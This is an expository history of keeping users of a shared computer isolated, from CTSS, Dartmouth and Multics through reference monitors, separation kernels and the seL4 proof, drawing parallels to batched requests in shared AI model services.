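# Isolating the users of a shared computer, from time-sharing mainframes to shared AI models

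## Why powerful computers are shared and what isolation means

A shared computer does work for several people or organisations over the same period. Isolation means that none of them can read or alter another's work, or deprive it of the computing resources it needs. Engineers first faced the problem of isolating users in the early 1960s with time-sharing, which let many people at typewriter terminals use a single mainframe at once. The problem returned with cloud computing, in which customers rent part of a provider's server, and again with AI services, in which one copy of a model answers many customers at once.

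In each case, a mediating layer stands between the users and the shared machine, made up of the hardware or software that every request must pass through. On a mainframe this was chiefly the supervisor, the privileged part of the operating system that assigns memory, devices and processor time. For an AI model it is a chain of programs that checks a customer's credentials, queues the request and runs the model on it. Nobody would need such a layer if every user could afford a separate machine, and the reasons they cannot have changed little in sixty years.

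### From batch processing to time-sharing

In the late 1950s most programmers seldom operated the computer themselves. They handed in punched cards, an operator ran the jobs in batches, and printed results came back later. McCarthy (1959), in *A Quick Service Computer*, put the wait at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) at between 3 and 36 hours. Because another attempt might take a day, programmers had the machine print out large parts of its memory whenever a program failed, then searched the printout for the error, perhaps looking at 20 values out of 1,000. McCarthy assumed that an average debugging run took 3 minutes, long enough to execute every instruction of a 500-instruction program 14,000 times. Someone stepping through the program by hand would seldom need to execute each instruction more than 10 times. The computer spent most of its time converting numbers from one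 format to another and reading and writing tape and cards.

Seating one programmer at the controls would have removed the delay, but it would have been far too expensive because the computer would stand idle while the programmer thought. McCarthy saw only one affordable solution, which was for the computer to "attend to other customers while one customer is reacting to some output".

A small MIT team demonstrated the first general-purpose time-sharing system, the Compatible Time-Sharing System (CTSS), in November 1961. *An Experimental Time-Sharing System* (Corbató, Daggett and Daley, 1962) explains that the supervisor runs each user's program for a short burst, in rotation. If every program gets a burst within about 0.2 seconds, roughly the human reaction time, each user seems to have a responsive machine of their own. When n users ask for service at once, each gets on average 1/n of the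 computer's speed. The team did not expect this slowdown to hinder debugging, since each reply needs so little computation. The first version was called "compatible" because it served three people at typewriters and gave the remaining time to ordinary batch work.

Scherr's *An Analysis of Time-Shared Computer Systems* (1965) measured the use of CTSS over 112 hours of weekday operation in the winter of 1964–65. Users spent an average of 35.2 seconds thinking, typing or reading between requests, and each request took an average of 0.88 seconds of processor time. One person alone would therefore have kept the processor busy about 2.4 per cent of the time. Keeping it fully busy would have taken about 40 people, ignoring the time needed to move their programs in and out of memory. An average of nearly 28 people shared the machine during working hours. With 30 users, the supervisor's own scheduling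 and input handling slowed programs by only about 5 per cent.

The machine, an IBM 7094, cost about $3.5 million (Walden and Van Vleck, 2011, *The Compatible Time Sharing System (1961–1973)*). It could serve about 30 users at a time, so the cost per user was about $117,000. That was still expensive, but low enough that a programmer could reasonably stop to think while using the machine.

### Tenants, and what isolation has to prevent

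A tenant is a person, customer or program whose data and work must stay apart from those of others on the same machine. The boundary between tenants is a matter of choice. *Multitenancy*, a glossary entry from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), defines a tenant broadly enough that it may be one person with a single login or a corporation with thousands. The definitions in *Cloud computing*, a publication of the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, also allow one company to hold several tenancies, for instance one for each department. The choice of boundary determines what counts as a leak. If a whole firm is one tenant, a document that passes from its lawyers to its sales staff has not leaked, because it has stayed within the same tenant.

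Reading, altering and starving correspond to the categories of security violation that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975): unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification and unauthorised denial of use. Unauthorised release includes observing only the pattern of someone's activity, from which an intruder can sometimes infer part of its content. An intruder can also modify information without seeing what has changed. Saltzer and Schroeder's examples of denial of use are crashing the system, disrupting its scheduler and firing a bullet into the computer.

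Starvation is harder to define than the other two, since sharing slows everyone down by design. Half of the requests that Scherr measured needed less than 0.05 seconds of processor time, while the average was 0.88, so a few heavy jobs accounted for most of the load and could delay many light ones. A supervisor can promise a tenant a minimum share of the machine, but it is much harder to promise that tenants will not notice one another. Under the ITU's definition, users in one tenancy should be "completely unaware" of those in another. CTSS did not meet this standard, because anyone could infer from a slow reply that other people were busy.

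Isolation also needs to guard against careless users, who may do as much damage as hostile ones. Around 1965, a CTSS user ran a large program that happened to issue an instruction telling the processor to execute that same instruction again. The processor kept repeating it and accepted no interruption until the operators reset it, and all active users lost their work. Walden and Van Vleck record that the user called it an honest mistake.

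A malicious user with an ordinary account is harder to stop, because locking the machine room does not stop someone who already has access to the system. Saltzer and Schroeder call this the biggest complication in a general-purpose computer that people use remotely. In every penetration exercise they knew of, covering a large number of such systems, users could write programs to obtain information without authorization.

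Another party is the operator of the machine, meaning the organisation running it, its staff and anybody who gains their powers. One Friday afternoon in 1966, a CTSS administrator accidentally swapped the password file with the message of the day, and everyone who logged in saw everyone's password. A user who noticed stopped the leak by deliberately crashing the machine with the same self-repeating instruction. This was probably the right choice, but it protected the other users' secrets by denying them use of the computer, which shows that the three aims of isolation can conflict.

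Isolating tenants from one another would not have prevented that accident, because that isolation did not restrict the administrator. Similarly, any mediating layer that the operator controls can protect tenants from careless and malicious neighbours but still leave the operator free to read everything. Protection against the operator has to come from something else, such as hardware that the operator cannot open, or a contract.

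### The 1970 task force on resource-sharing systems

The US Department of Defense took up these questions in 1967. Its contractors and military centres wanted time-sharing systems, but its security directives prohibited operating them. Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation chaired a task force on the problem. The task force presented its report, the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), as the first attempt to codify the subject. It used "resource-sharing" for any system that divides its memory, arithmetic units and peripheral equipment among simultaneous users.

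Until then, people had usually secured a computer by putting all of it in a guarded place. That no longer worked once terminals were far from the machine and people with different security clearances shared it. The task force distinguished two situations. In a closed environment, cleared users work at physically protected terminals over protected lines, and the members judged that existing technology could make such a system acceptably secure. In an open environment, some users have no clearance, and neither their terminals nor their lines are protected. Existing technology could not secure such a system, and the members thought it unwise to put sensitive information in one unless its owners could accept a significant risk of accidental disclosure. They added that, where the workload allowed, the cheapest solution might be to use two computers, one for classified work and one for everything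 else.

They also ranked systems by how much a user can make the machine do. In the systems that are easiest to secure, users choose among fixed programs and supply only the inputs. Next come systems that interpret a user's commands one by one, then those that accept programs in a limited set of languages. In the hardest to secure, users write whatever they like, including new programming languages. Each step makes security harder because it gives the user more direct control of the hardware.

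The task force distinguished accidental disclosure from deliberate penetration and left mob attacks on the building out of scope. A failing circuit or a program error might accidentally link one user's information to another's. An intruder might exploit a "trap door", a way around the controls that a programmer had left open or that nobody had noticed in the design. The members traced possible leaks to software, hardware, communication lines, the physical surroundings, and staff and their procedures, and small weaknesses in separate places could add up to a serious one. They named operators, system programmers and maintenance engineers among the people who could disable or reveal the protections.

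The Defense Science Board task force acknowledged that operating systems were already too large for anyone to test under every condition, and it saw no way to estimate the overall probability of a leak. Saltzer and Schroeder later explained that security is hard to prove because it is a negative requirement. To prove that nothing unauthorised can happen, designers must show that they have anticipated every possible threat.

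A public cloud or AI service is in most respects an open environment. Encryption now protects the line, but nobody vets the customers, and the provider has no control over the devices they use. The task force's pessimism was about the technology of 1970. Much of what engineers have built since is an attempt to overcome the limits of that technology, beginning with the reference monitor, which checks every access that a program makes to data or devices.

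### A language model as a shared machine

A language model is a program that takes text and computes how probable each possible next token is. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word. The input text, called the prompt, includes the user's question and any instructions the service adds. To produce a reply, the software runs the model on the prompt, picks a next token according to the probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on the prompt and on the model's weights, which are numbers set during training. A large model has billions of them. Ordinary use doesn't change the weights, so thousands of customers can use the same copy without leaving a trace in it, unless the operator later trains the model on their conversations.

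The economic reason for sharing that copy is much the same as it was for CTSS. The weights of a large model fill the memory of one or more expensive accelerators, processors built for the model's arithmetic, and a customer doesn't need them while reading a reply. A second reason, which did not apply to the mainframe, is that one fetch of weights from an accelerator's memory can serve many requests. Producing a token requires fetching weights, which is slow compared with the arithmetic that follows. The inference engine, the software that runs the model, therefore combines requests from different customers into a batch. CTSS users took turns on the processor, whereas an AI service has to keep customers separate while processing their text together in the same calculation.

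An AI service that only returns text belongs near the easy end of the task force's scale, because customers supply inputs to a program they cannot change. If the model can also write and run code for a customer, the service moves to the hard end.

Saltzer and Schroeder warned that every mechanism shared between users is a potential path for information between them, so anything tenants share is a place to look for leaks. They share memory, which might hold several users' programs in a mainframe's core store, or intermediate results for many customers' prompts beside the model's weights on an accelerator. They share processor time, so each tenant's delays depend on what the others are doing. They often share caches, which keep recent data or results for reuse. If one tenant's work has already put an item in the cache, another tenant's request for that item comes back measurably sooner.

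Users also share devices and services. These were once printers, tape drives and telephone lines, and for an AI model they include search tools and databases. The Defense Science Board task force noted that faulty switching equipment could connect the computer to the wrong terminal and so send a correct answer to the wrong person, even when the computer itself worked correctly.

Stored data remains after a user's session ends. CTSS first kept each user's files on a separate magnetic tape, and later moved them all to one disk, with a directory for each user. People soon wanted to use each other's files, and Walden and Van Vleck call the importance of online file systems and file sharing the biggest discovery of the CTSS experience. Complete isolation would have prevented this sharing, because Saltzer and Schroeder define it as separating users into compartments with no flow of information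 or control between them. The designers of most shared systems have therefore had to provide ways for users to share, and then work out who may use them.

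## A separate computer in front of the shared one

A mediating layer can run on the same processor as the users' programs, as the CTSS supervisor did, or on a separate computer. The extra computer costs money, but a user's program that takes over the shared machine does not automatically take over the mediator. How much protection this gives depends on what the extra computer controls. At Dartmouth College in the 1960s, it handled the terminals and scheduled the work. In a 1973 proposal, it also determined which disks and tapes the shared machine could physically reach.

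### One RUN command at Dartmouth

The Dartmouth Time-Sharing System served large numbers of undergraduates as well as faculty research. It divided the work between two General Electric computers, according to the company's *The Dartmouth Time-Sharing System* (1965). The Datanet-30 handled the teletypes and held the master executive, the program that determined what ran and when. The GE-235 compiled and ran the users' programs. A direct line between the computers carried control signals, while programs and results passed through a disc unit that either computer could access.

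A user typed a program as numbered lines, then typed RUN without a number. The Datanet-30 scanned the teletype lines 110 times a second, once for every bit a teletype could send. Each character took 11 bits, so a teletype could send ten characters a second. When a carriage return completed a line, the Datanet-30 treated the line as program text if it began with a number and as a command otherwise. It added a task for each command to a list and worked through the list between scans.

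General Electric's *GE-200 Series Time-Sharing Operating System Reference Manual* (1967) describes the next steps for a version that supported up to 40 teletypes. The Datanet-30 passed instructions through the "Mailbox", 14 words in the GE-235's memory, and could interrupt the GE-235 to make it read them. If the user had changed the program since its last edit, the GE-235 first sorted the lines into numerical order. Another message started the run. It contained the user number, the name of the language, such as BASIC, and the address of a disc area reserved for that teletype. The GE-235 fetched the compiler from the disc if it was not already in memory, translated the program and began to execute it.

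The Datanet-30 also timed each job's turns. The first two turns lasted 3 seconds each, the next five lasted 6 seconds each, and any after that lasted 12. When a turn ran out, the Datanet-30 sent the GE-235 a message to dump the program. The GE-235 copied the program's memory to the teletype's disc area, recorded the running time for billing, and started the next job. To resume the program later, it read the same area back and continued from the interrupted instruction. When the program finished, its output went to the disc, and the Datanet-30 typed it out for the user.

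This arrangement kept users from interfering with one another. Each had a separate working area on the disc, and the GE-235 worked on one user's program at a time. In each round, every waiting job got a turn before any job got a second, so a long calculation could not shut out short ones. The schedule was kept in the memory of the Datanet-30, where no user's program ran. Users could still delay one another when requests piled up, causing waits of 5 to 10 seconds. The disc was the bottleneck, limiting the GE-235 to about 80 per cent of its capacity.

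Nobody designed the system to keep secrets from a determined intruder. The GE-235 had to request permission from the Datanet-30 before dumping a program, but this was only a convention between two pieces of software. The GE-235 had its own connection to the disc, so a program that gained full control of it could probably have read everyone's files. Such a program could also reach the Mailbox. The main obstacle was that users wrote in languages such as BASIC and ALGOL, which gave them little direct control of the hardware. Deleted work also remained on the disc, because the UNSAVE command blanked out only the user number and program name in a catalogue. The program itself stayed until another user whose number fell in the same group saved a program of the same size class.

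Other front ends of the period also depended on the main machine's cooperation. The BCC-500, a time-shared computer from the Berkeley Computer Corporation, had a dedicated processor for its terminals. Heckel and Lampson (1977), in *A Terminal-Oriented Communication System*, explain that this processor relied on the main machine to stop sending output when the processor's buffers filled up. To protect the processor from users' programs, the designers routed all commands from those programs through the supervisor on the main machine, which suspended any program that did not stop when told to.

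### Changing colours

The US military needed a stronger guarantee, because it had to process information at several levels of classification and did not trust any operating system to keep them apart. It usually processed one level at a time, a practice called periods processing. Walker defined the practice in *The advent of trusted computer operating systems* (1980). The computer runs at one level for a period, then the staff stop it, clear it and restart it at another.

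Operators called the changeover "changing colors". They had to shut down the operating system, remove or overwrite everything in storage, and start a fresh system for the next level. *Encapsulation* (Bisbey and Popek, 1973) reports that a single change took an hour or more at some installations. Managers set rigid schedules to limit the lost time, so anyone with urgent work at a different level had to wait.

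Anderson (1976), in *Computer Security Requirements*, estimated what this cost the US Air Force. He judged, from experience rather than a survey, that about 75 per cent of its general-purpose systems relied mainly on periods processing. Assuming two changes a day, each taking 10 minutes on smaller machines and 20 on larger ones, he put the lost machine time at about $2.25 million a year. He saw no easy way to measure the cost of work that could not be done because the machine was running at another level, so he left it out.

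### Encapsulation

Bisbey and Popek, at the University of Southern California, wanted to keep the separation but remove most of the delay. They had little hope of repairing existing operating systems. They wrote that breaking into one took a skilled person little more effort than a hard Sunday crossword. One organisation had spent several million dollars on a secure version of an existing system, and an outside team had quickly breached it.

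They first considered a hypervisor, or virtual machine monitor, a program that gives each operating system what looks like a separate computer. They liked the separation it offered but rejected it for existing equipment. A hypervisor has to simulate every instruction that could affect other users, above all those for input and output. This slows programs down and, more importantly, makes the hypervisor complicated and therefore hard to certify. Some computers could not support a hypervisor without hardware changes, and engineers would have to write and certify a new one for each model.

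The proposed alternative was to move the mediator out of the shared machine and into a minicomputer, which would control switches in the read and write circuits of the disks and tape drives. Each security level would have its own operating system and devices, and the shared machine could reach only the devices that the minicomputer had switched on. Dartmouth had no such physical barrier. An intruder who took complete control of the Secret operating system would still have no electrical path to the Top Secret disks.

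To change levels, the minicomputer would trigger the shared machine's normal start-up sequence, which would load a small program from the minicomputer. That program would copy out everything in the machine's memory. The minicomputer would then reset the switches, and the small program would load the memory image of the next operating system, which would resume where it had stopped.

The operating systems needed only minor changes. Before each swap they had to bring their devices to rest and save any data that the start-up sequence would destroy. For IBM's OS/360 this meant adding one software switch and a small routine. Security did not depend on these preparations. A system that failed to prepare might not restart at its next turn, but it could not prevent the swap or gain access to another level's disks.

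Bisbey and Popek also allowed for some sharing. A switch could have a third setting, read-only, which let a higher-level system read a lower one's disks but not write to them, so information could flow up but not down. If the lower system had been interrupted halfway through updating a file, the higher one could read the half-finished version. Some operating systems, such as Tenex, needed extra changes because they recorded the date on a file whenever anyone read it, which a read-only disk would not allow.

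They estimated that the hardware would cost about $53,000, including three operator's consoles and a disk for the minicomputer. The most uncertain items were two devices to connect the minicomputer to the shared machine, which they guessed would cost $10,000 each. The total left out the links for triggering a restart remotely. Proving the minicomputer's security code correct would take highly competent specialists roughly two person-years. Almost all of this work would be needed only once, because the same design would work with different manufacturers' machines, and changes to the large operating systems would not affect the proof. The proof would not cover the compiler, the program that turns the proven code into machine instructions. Walker pointed out in 1980 that nobody could yet verify a compiler, so developers had to rely on testing it.

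The swap was supposed to take a few seconds. Suppose it takes 5 seconds and each level's turn lasts 60 seconds, including the swap. The machine then does useful work for 55 seconds in every 60 and loses 8.3 per cent of its time. Slower changeovers need much longer turns to keep the loss that low:

| Time for one changeover | Length of turn that loses 8.3 per cent | Full round of four levels |
|---|---|---|
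| 5 seconds | 1 minute | 4 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 4 hours | 16 hours |
| 1 hour | 12 hours | 2 days |

The main benefit is a shorter wait. A job that just misses its level's turn waits about 3 minutes with the fast swap and 36 hours with the hour-long changeover. Three minutes is acceptable for a batch job but not for somebody typing at a terminal. Bisbey and Popek proposed encapsulation only for batch systems, including those that accept jobs from remote sites.

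Swapping this quickly also requires more equipment. A swap takes seconds because it moves only the contents of memory. Each level's disks and tapes stay connected, and the minicomputer switches them on or off. Every level therefore needs its own devices and its own copy of much of the same software. If a job needed more drives than its level had, the operators would have to go back to making changes by hand.

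### What became of the idea

Bisbey and Popek estimated the cost of their unit but did not report building one. The Air Force had a similar design, the Job Stream Separator, in which a minicomputer with access to the main machine's memory would automate the changeover. Anderson evaluated it using estimates of $685,000 for development and $75,000 for each installation from MITRE, a research organisation that worked for the military. The separator had to copy a level's whole working environment from one storage medium to another, so he expected a change to take about 10 minutes, the same time he had assumed for manual changes on smaller machines.

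Anderson advised the Air Force not to pursue the separator. He projected that about 828 Air Force systems would be using periods processing in 1980, losing time worth roughly $2.1 million a year. Equipping them all with separators at $75,000 each would cost $62 million. Even if the price fell by nine tenths, running the separators would cost $4.1 million a year, about twice as much as the time lost to periods processing. This argument depends heavily on his low estimate of what periods processing cost. Anderson acknowledged in a footnote that MITRE had found the separator worthwhile even at a few military command sites, and he attributed the difference to his own very cautious, possibly unrealistic, figures. If changeovers took an hour and urgent work had to wait for them, the separator would look considerably better.

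Another approach was to make the front end more capable. In 1975 the Air Force began developing a secure communications processor, SCOMP, and Honeywell won the contract with a modified version of its Level 6 minicomputer. *SFEP Subsystem Specification* (Bonneau, Carnall and Hall, 1976) described how the processor would sit between a large Honeywell computer and its outside connections, including users' terminals and networks such as the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. It would handle traffic at several levels of classification at the same time, so it had to keep the levels apart.

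It would do this with a security kernel, a small body of privileged code that checks every access to memory, devices and communication lines. A program could read an item only if its clearance was at least as high as the item's classification. It also could not read from one level while writing to a lower one, unless specialists had shown that it would not leak information. An added hardware module would enforce the kernel's decisions, even on data moving directly between devices and memory. The kernel would run in the most privileged of at least three protected zones, and its designers would have to prove it correct against a mathematical model.

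The Air Force ended the project early and never approved the specification, which its reviewers found inconsistent and hard to follow. Honeywell continued with its own money, and SCOMP became a product with its own operating system. Benzel (1984), in *Analysis of a Kernel Verification*, called it the first commercially available operating system to be formally verified. *Secure Communications Processor (SCOMP). STOP Release 2.1* records that the Defense Department's Computer Security Center later gave it a Class A1 rating, the highest in the center's criteria. A later project, described in Cryptosmith's *LOCK*, aimed to exceed that standard, and its developers installed a couple of dozen systems in military command centres. These projects succeeded, but on a small scale compared with the number of military computers that still ran at one level at a time.

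Walker suggested two uses for small trusted computers of this kind. One was to put them in front of the mainframes on a military network, where every computer and terminal then had to operate at the same security level. Trusted front ends would let groups of machines operate at different levels on the same network without changes to the mainframes.

The other was a "Guard" between two ordinary databases at different levels. A user of the lower system could send a query up through the Guard to the higher one. An operator or a program would remove any information from the reply that the user was not cleared to see. The Guard would then show the edited reply to a security officer, who decided its classification, and would send it down only if that classification was low enough. The computer made sure that nothing bypassed the officer, but a person still had to judge the content, which limited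 how many queries the Guard could handle.

### The Distributed Secure System

By the early 1980s computers had become cheap enough that different security levels might no longer need to share a processor. Rushby (1981), in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, argued that designers should think of a secure system as separate machines, with a few trusted functions controlling what passes between them. A separation kernel can imitate that arrangement inside one processor. Rushby and Randell (1983) built it from physically separate machines, as described in *A Distributed Secure System*.

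In Rushby and Randell's design, each ordinary Unix computer serves a single security partition, meaning one group of users and data at one security level. These hosts are untrusted, and they run at full speed because nothing inside them has to check classifications. A few small, specialised computers provide the security by controlling communication between the hosts and storing files from several levels.

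The hosts form one system through the Newcastle Connection, software written at Newcastle University that links Unix machines without changes to their operating systems or users' programs. In a later retrospective, Randell and Rushby listed remote procedure calls among the techniques behind such systems. These calls let a program on one machine run a routine on another as if it were local. The longer report, also titled *A Distributed Secure System*, explains that the combined system looks to its users like a single Unix system with several security levels. Rushby and Randell demonstrated a first prototype with several partitions and a shared secure file store, and planned a much more complete one.

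The design uses the Defense Science Board task force's two-computer solution and adds a controlled way for the machines to exchange information. It avoids both the swapping that encapsulation requires and the complexity of a secure mainframe. But it loses some of the economy of sharing, because an idle Secret host can't take work from an overloaded Top Secret host. That tradeoff was reasonable for inexpensive Unix machines, though it would have been a poor one for a mainframe like the one that ran CTSS.

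### Tenants inside the machine together

A front end controls what enters and leaves the shared machine and, with switches like Bisbey and Popek's, which devices are attached to it. It cannot control what two programs do to each other while both are inside. On an encapsulated computer, everyone working at the Secret level would share one operating system, with all the weaknesses that made encapsulation necessary. A break-in would expose only that level's data, which is a large improvement for an army but does not protect the other people at the Secret level.

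Treating each person as a separate level would isolate users from one another, but the swaps would take too long. With 30 users, about as many as CTSS served, 60-second turns would leave each person waiting 29 minutes for the next turn. With 10-second turns, the wait would still be nearly 5 minutes, and 5-second swaps would use up half the machine's time. Dartmouth managed 3-second turns partly because it swapped only one user's program and working data, at most 6,000 words; its own software stayed in place and therefore had to be trusted.

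Taking turns also fails when users need the same data at the same moment. Anderson's example was a system that tracked the Air Force's transport flights. It held classified and unclassified data for users with and without clearances, and nobody could schedule separate periods for them because events determined when they needed the system. Some mechanism inside the computer therefore had to compare each user's clearance with the classification of each item requested.

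SCOMP was originally planned as the front end for a secure version of Multics, a large time-sharing operating system that was to have its own security kernel. SCOMP could label each message correctly and deliver it to the right place, but if the mainframe then mixed Secret and Top Secret data in its memory, the labels would be worthless. The gateway of an AI service has the same limitation. It can check who sent a request and choose which copy of the model receives it, but it cannot keep two customers' text apart once both are in the same batch. The software and hardware that process the batch must keep the text separate.

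## Supervisors and security kernels inside the shared machine

When several users' programs share one memory, the processor has to check every address a program uses, and only the supervisor may change what the check allows. A standard IBM 7094 had no such check, so the running program controlled the whole machine. This did little harm while jobs ran one at a time.

To share the machine, MIT ordered extra hardware from IBM. Walden and Van Vleck explain that the modified 7094 had two banks of memory, one for the supervisor and one for users' programs, and two modes. While a user's program ran, the processor did not carry out certain instructions, including those for input and output and those that switched banks. If the program issued one, the processor "trapped", meaning it stopped the program and took its next instruction from the supervisor.

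Two more additions, a relocation register and boundary registers, confined each program to its own part of the users' bank. In a simplified example, the supervisor loads a 4,000-word program starting at word 8,000. The processor adds 8,000 to every address the program uses, so a request for word 1,500 goes to word 9,500. A request for word 4,500 would go to word 12,500, beyond the program's boundary, so the processor traps. Only the supervisor could set the boundary registers, as Corbató recalled in *On Building Systems That Will Fail* (1991). A timer returned control to the supervisor at intervals, so a program could not normally keep the processor by never finishing.

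A confined program still needed the supervisor's help to read a file or type a result. It got this help by deliberately issuing a forbidden instruction, together with the name of the service it wanted. The processor trapped, and the supervisor looked up the name and jumped to the matching routine. The program could not choose the address at which the supervisor began to run, which kept it from jumping into the middle of a routine, past the routine's checks.

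### The password file

None of this hardware failed when CTSS displayed its password file in 1966. The cause was an old assumption in the text editor.

CTSS let only one person at a time work in each directory, so its editor used a fixed name for its temporary file. But about a dozen system programmers had come to share the system directory, which held both the password file and the message of the day. They found the rule a nuisance and persuaded Corbató to exempt them. Two of them then used the editor at the same time, which swapped their temporary files and put the contents of the password file in the message of the day.

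In Corbató's account, the passwords kept appearing for 15 or 20 minutes, until a user telephoned the administrator and the staff shut the system down. Walden and Van Vleck write instead that a user crashed the machine on purpose. Either way, the programmers involved had permission to change both files, so the hardware had no forbidden access to stop.

### Segments, rings and gates

Boundary registers mark out one continuous stretch of memory, and a program can read, change or run anything inside it. There is therefore no simple way to let two users run the same routine without either being able to alter it. Multics, the successor to CTSS that MIT started with Bell Laboratories and General Electric, divided storage into segments. Each segment held a program or data, up to 262,144 words, and had its own permissions.

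*Protection and the Control of Information Sharing in Multics* (Saltzer, 1974) describes two layers of checking. The first was an access control list for each segment, which listed who could read, write or execute it. Every process carried a label that it could not forge, giving a person, a project and a compartment, such as Jones.Inventory.a. An entry in the list could admit Jones on any project, or everyone working on Inventory. A process whose label matched no entry had no access to the segment.

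The second layer was in the processor, because searching a list at every memory reference would have been far too slow. When a process asked to use a segment, the supervisor consulted the list and wrote a descriptor, a short record of the segment's location, its length and what the process could do with it. The processor then checked the descriptor at every reference. Each process had its own table of descriptors, so one user could write to a segment that another could only read. If the owner changed the list, the supervisor immediately updated every descriptor derived from it.

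Multics replaced the two modes with eight rings, numbered from 0, the most privileged, to 7. A program could use descriptors marked with its own ring number or a higher one. To call a program in a more privileged ring, it had to enter through a gate, an entry point designated by that program's author. The processor also checked that the caller had access to any addresses it passed. Ordinary users could build protected programs in the same way, such as a database that gave callers statistics but never the underlying records.

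The Multics processor determined a program's privileges from the segment that supplied the current instruction, so if the supervisor jumped into a user's program by mistake, that program ran with only its usual privileges. Multics also cleared storage before giving it to a new user, which Dartmouth's system had not done.

The checks themselves could leak information. An early version of Multics warned users who put a nonexistent person on an access list. The designers removed the warning because anyone could have used it to find out who had an account.

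### The malicious user

In 1972 the US Air Force convened a panel to plan research on computers that people with different clearances could share. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) presented the panel's conclusions. The central threat was a malicious user with a legitimate account who writes programs to take over the operating system. Manufacturers had designed their systems to contain accidents because they considered an attack by a commercial customer unrealistic.

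Some organisations tested their systems with "tiger teams", specialists who tried to break in. Every attempt the panel knew of had succeeded, but the panel still considered this a poor test of security, because a failed attempt would show only that one team had not found a flaw.

The panel wanted designers to start from an exact statement of who may do what. It suggested an access matrix, with a row for each subject, such as a user or a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file or device. For a small payroll system the matrix might look like this:

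| | Payroll file | Tax program | Printer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | Read, write | Execute | Write |
| Auditor | Read | None | Write |
| Programmer | None | Read, write, execute | Write |

A Multics access control list corresponds to one column. A reference monitor checks every access against the matrix, and Anderson set three requirements for the hardware and software that do the checking:

- It must be tamper-proof, because a program that can alter it can give itself any permission.
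- It must always be invoked. If some programs run without it, they become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same standard.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know whether it meets the other two requirements.

The report's example was GCOS III, the operating system of the Honeywell 635. The machine had a bounds register that kept each user's program within its own memory. But programs had to call the supervisor for input and output, and most of GCOS III ran in a supervisor state in which the processor suspended bounds checking, so the check was not always invoked. Even if GCOS III itself is counted as the check during those calls, it and its supporting software contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. It was also not tamper-proof, as several successful penetrations had shown. Anderson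 thought a similar criticism applied to every other commercial system.

The companion volume, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972), explains why designers suspended the checks. A supervisor routine often has to access the memory of the program that called it. On a machine with only two modes, it could do so only in supervisor state, which also gave it access to every other user's memory. If a program asks the supervisor to place a line of input at an address belonging to another user, the bounds register does not stop the supervisor from writing there, although it would stop the program itself. Protection then depends on whether the programmer who wrote the routine remembered to check the address. On most machines, the routine could not even identify its caller.

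With descriptors, most supervisor routines could run with only the caller's permissions. Only the code that recorded permissions and managed descriptors would then need full privilege. Anderson called this code, together with the access controls, the security kernel, and expected it to be much smaller than a whole operating system. It had to be small enough to analyse, which in practice meant small enough for people to prove it correct.

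Even a perfect reference monitor depends on the system identifying the user correctly, on the building and communication lines being secure, and on the hardware working. Anderson also warned that a compiler could insert a trap door into correct code, so somebody would have to certify the compiler or check its output.

### How Multics fared

The panel regarded Multics as one of the best starting points, but its supervisor was still too large. Saltzer counted about 2,000 program modules, about 300 of which ran in the most protected area. He estimated 200 lines per module, or about 60,000 lines in that area, and a mistake or deliberate trap door in any of them could have defeated the protection. Some of the code was there because calls between rings had been slow on the original hardware, some because programmers had taken shortcuts to get the system running, and some because nobody had worked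 out which parts of a complicated program needed protecting. He thought a redesign might shrink the protected area by up to a factor of ten.

He also worried about the values that users passed through the gates. The processor checked whether a caller was allowed to use an address, but not whether a number was valid for the routine receiving it. For some routines, an auditor had to trace hundreds of lines of code to learn whether a bad value could do harm. The telephone equipment had a simpler weakness. With one type of modem, if a user accidentally hung up while the computer was sending output, the next caller on that line could receive the rest of it and take control of the session.

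Saltzer described these as possible ways in for an attacker, not known holes. For an Air Force evaluation published the same year, Paul Karger and Roger Schell, who had managed the Anderson study for the Air Force, attacked Multics mainly on its original GE 645 hardware, where software simulated the rings. They found an unusual combination of instructions for which the processor skipped the access check. They also found supervisor routines that did not properly check what users passed to them, so an ordinary program could gain the supervisor's powers.

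Karger and Schell concluded that Multics was not secure enough for open use at several levels of classification, but that its design was significantly better than that of other contemporary systems and a sound basis for a secure one. They considered Multics acceptable where everyone had at least a Secret clearance and nobody was hostile. The Air Force wanted a much stronger guarantee, and the newer hardware, which enforced the rings directly, solved only part of the problem.

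### Separation kernels

Making the kernel smaller does not help much if other programs have to break its rules. A printing program on a military system has to read files at every classification level and then delete them. Deleting a file counts as writing to it, so the program breaks the rule against reading at one level while writing to a lower one. Designers exempted such programs from the rule and called them trusted. Rushby objected in 1981 that a proof about the kernel showed little about the whole system, because the system's security also depended on these programs, which the proof did not cover.

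Rushby's separation kernel divides one processor into partitions that imitate separate machines, without interpreting security classifications. Partitions have their own memory and devices and can communicate only through channels the designer has specified. When the kernel switches partitions, it saves the first one's registers and loads the second's. Each partition should then run exactly as it would on its own computer. Trusted functions such as printing have their own partitions, and their designers can examine them separately.

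In the proof, the designers imagine cutting every permitted channel, then show that no partition can affect another, just as if they were unconnected computers. If that holds, the permitted channels must be the only paths between partitions. A trusted program at the end of each channel controls what passes along it, which leaves the kernel a task narrow enough to state precisely.

### The seL4 proof

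Early verification projects usually did not verify the code. SCOMP's Class A1 rating required a formal proof about its design, but only an informal argument that the program matched the design. In *seL4*, Heiser identifies seL4 as the first operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof that its implementation was correct.

seL4 is a microkernel, which means that it keeps only the functions that need full privilege, such as managing memory, switching between programs and passing messages. File systems and most device drivers run above it as ordinary confined programs. A program can use an object only if it holds a capability, an unforgeable token that identifies the object and the permitted operations. A program's capabilities correspond to its row in the access matrix.

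Gerwin Klein, Gernot Heiser and their colleagues in Australia completed the first proof, covering about 8,700 lines of C, in 2009. They wrote a specification of what each kernel operation should do and then proved that the C code could do only what the specification allowed. They used Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel cannot crash or run into undefined behaviour, whatever a user's program asks it to do.

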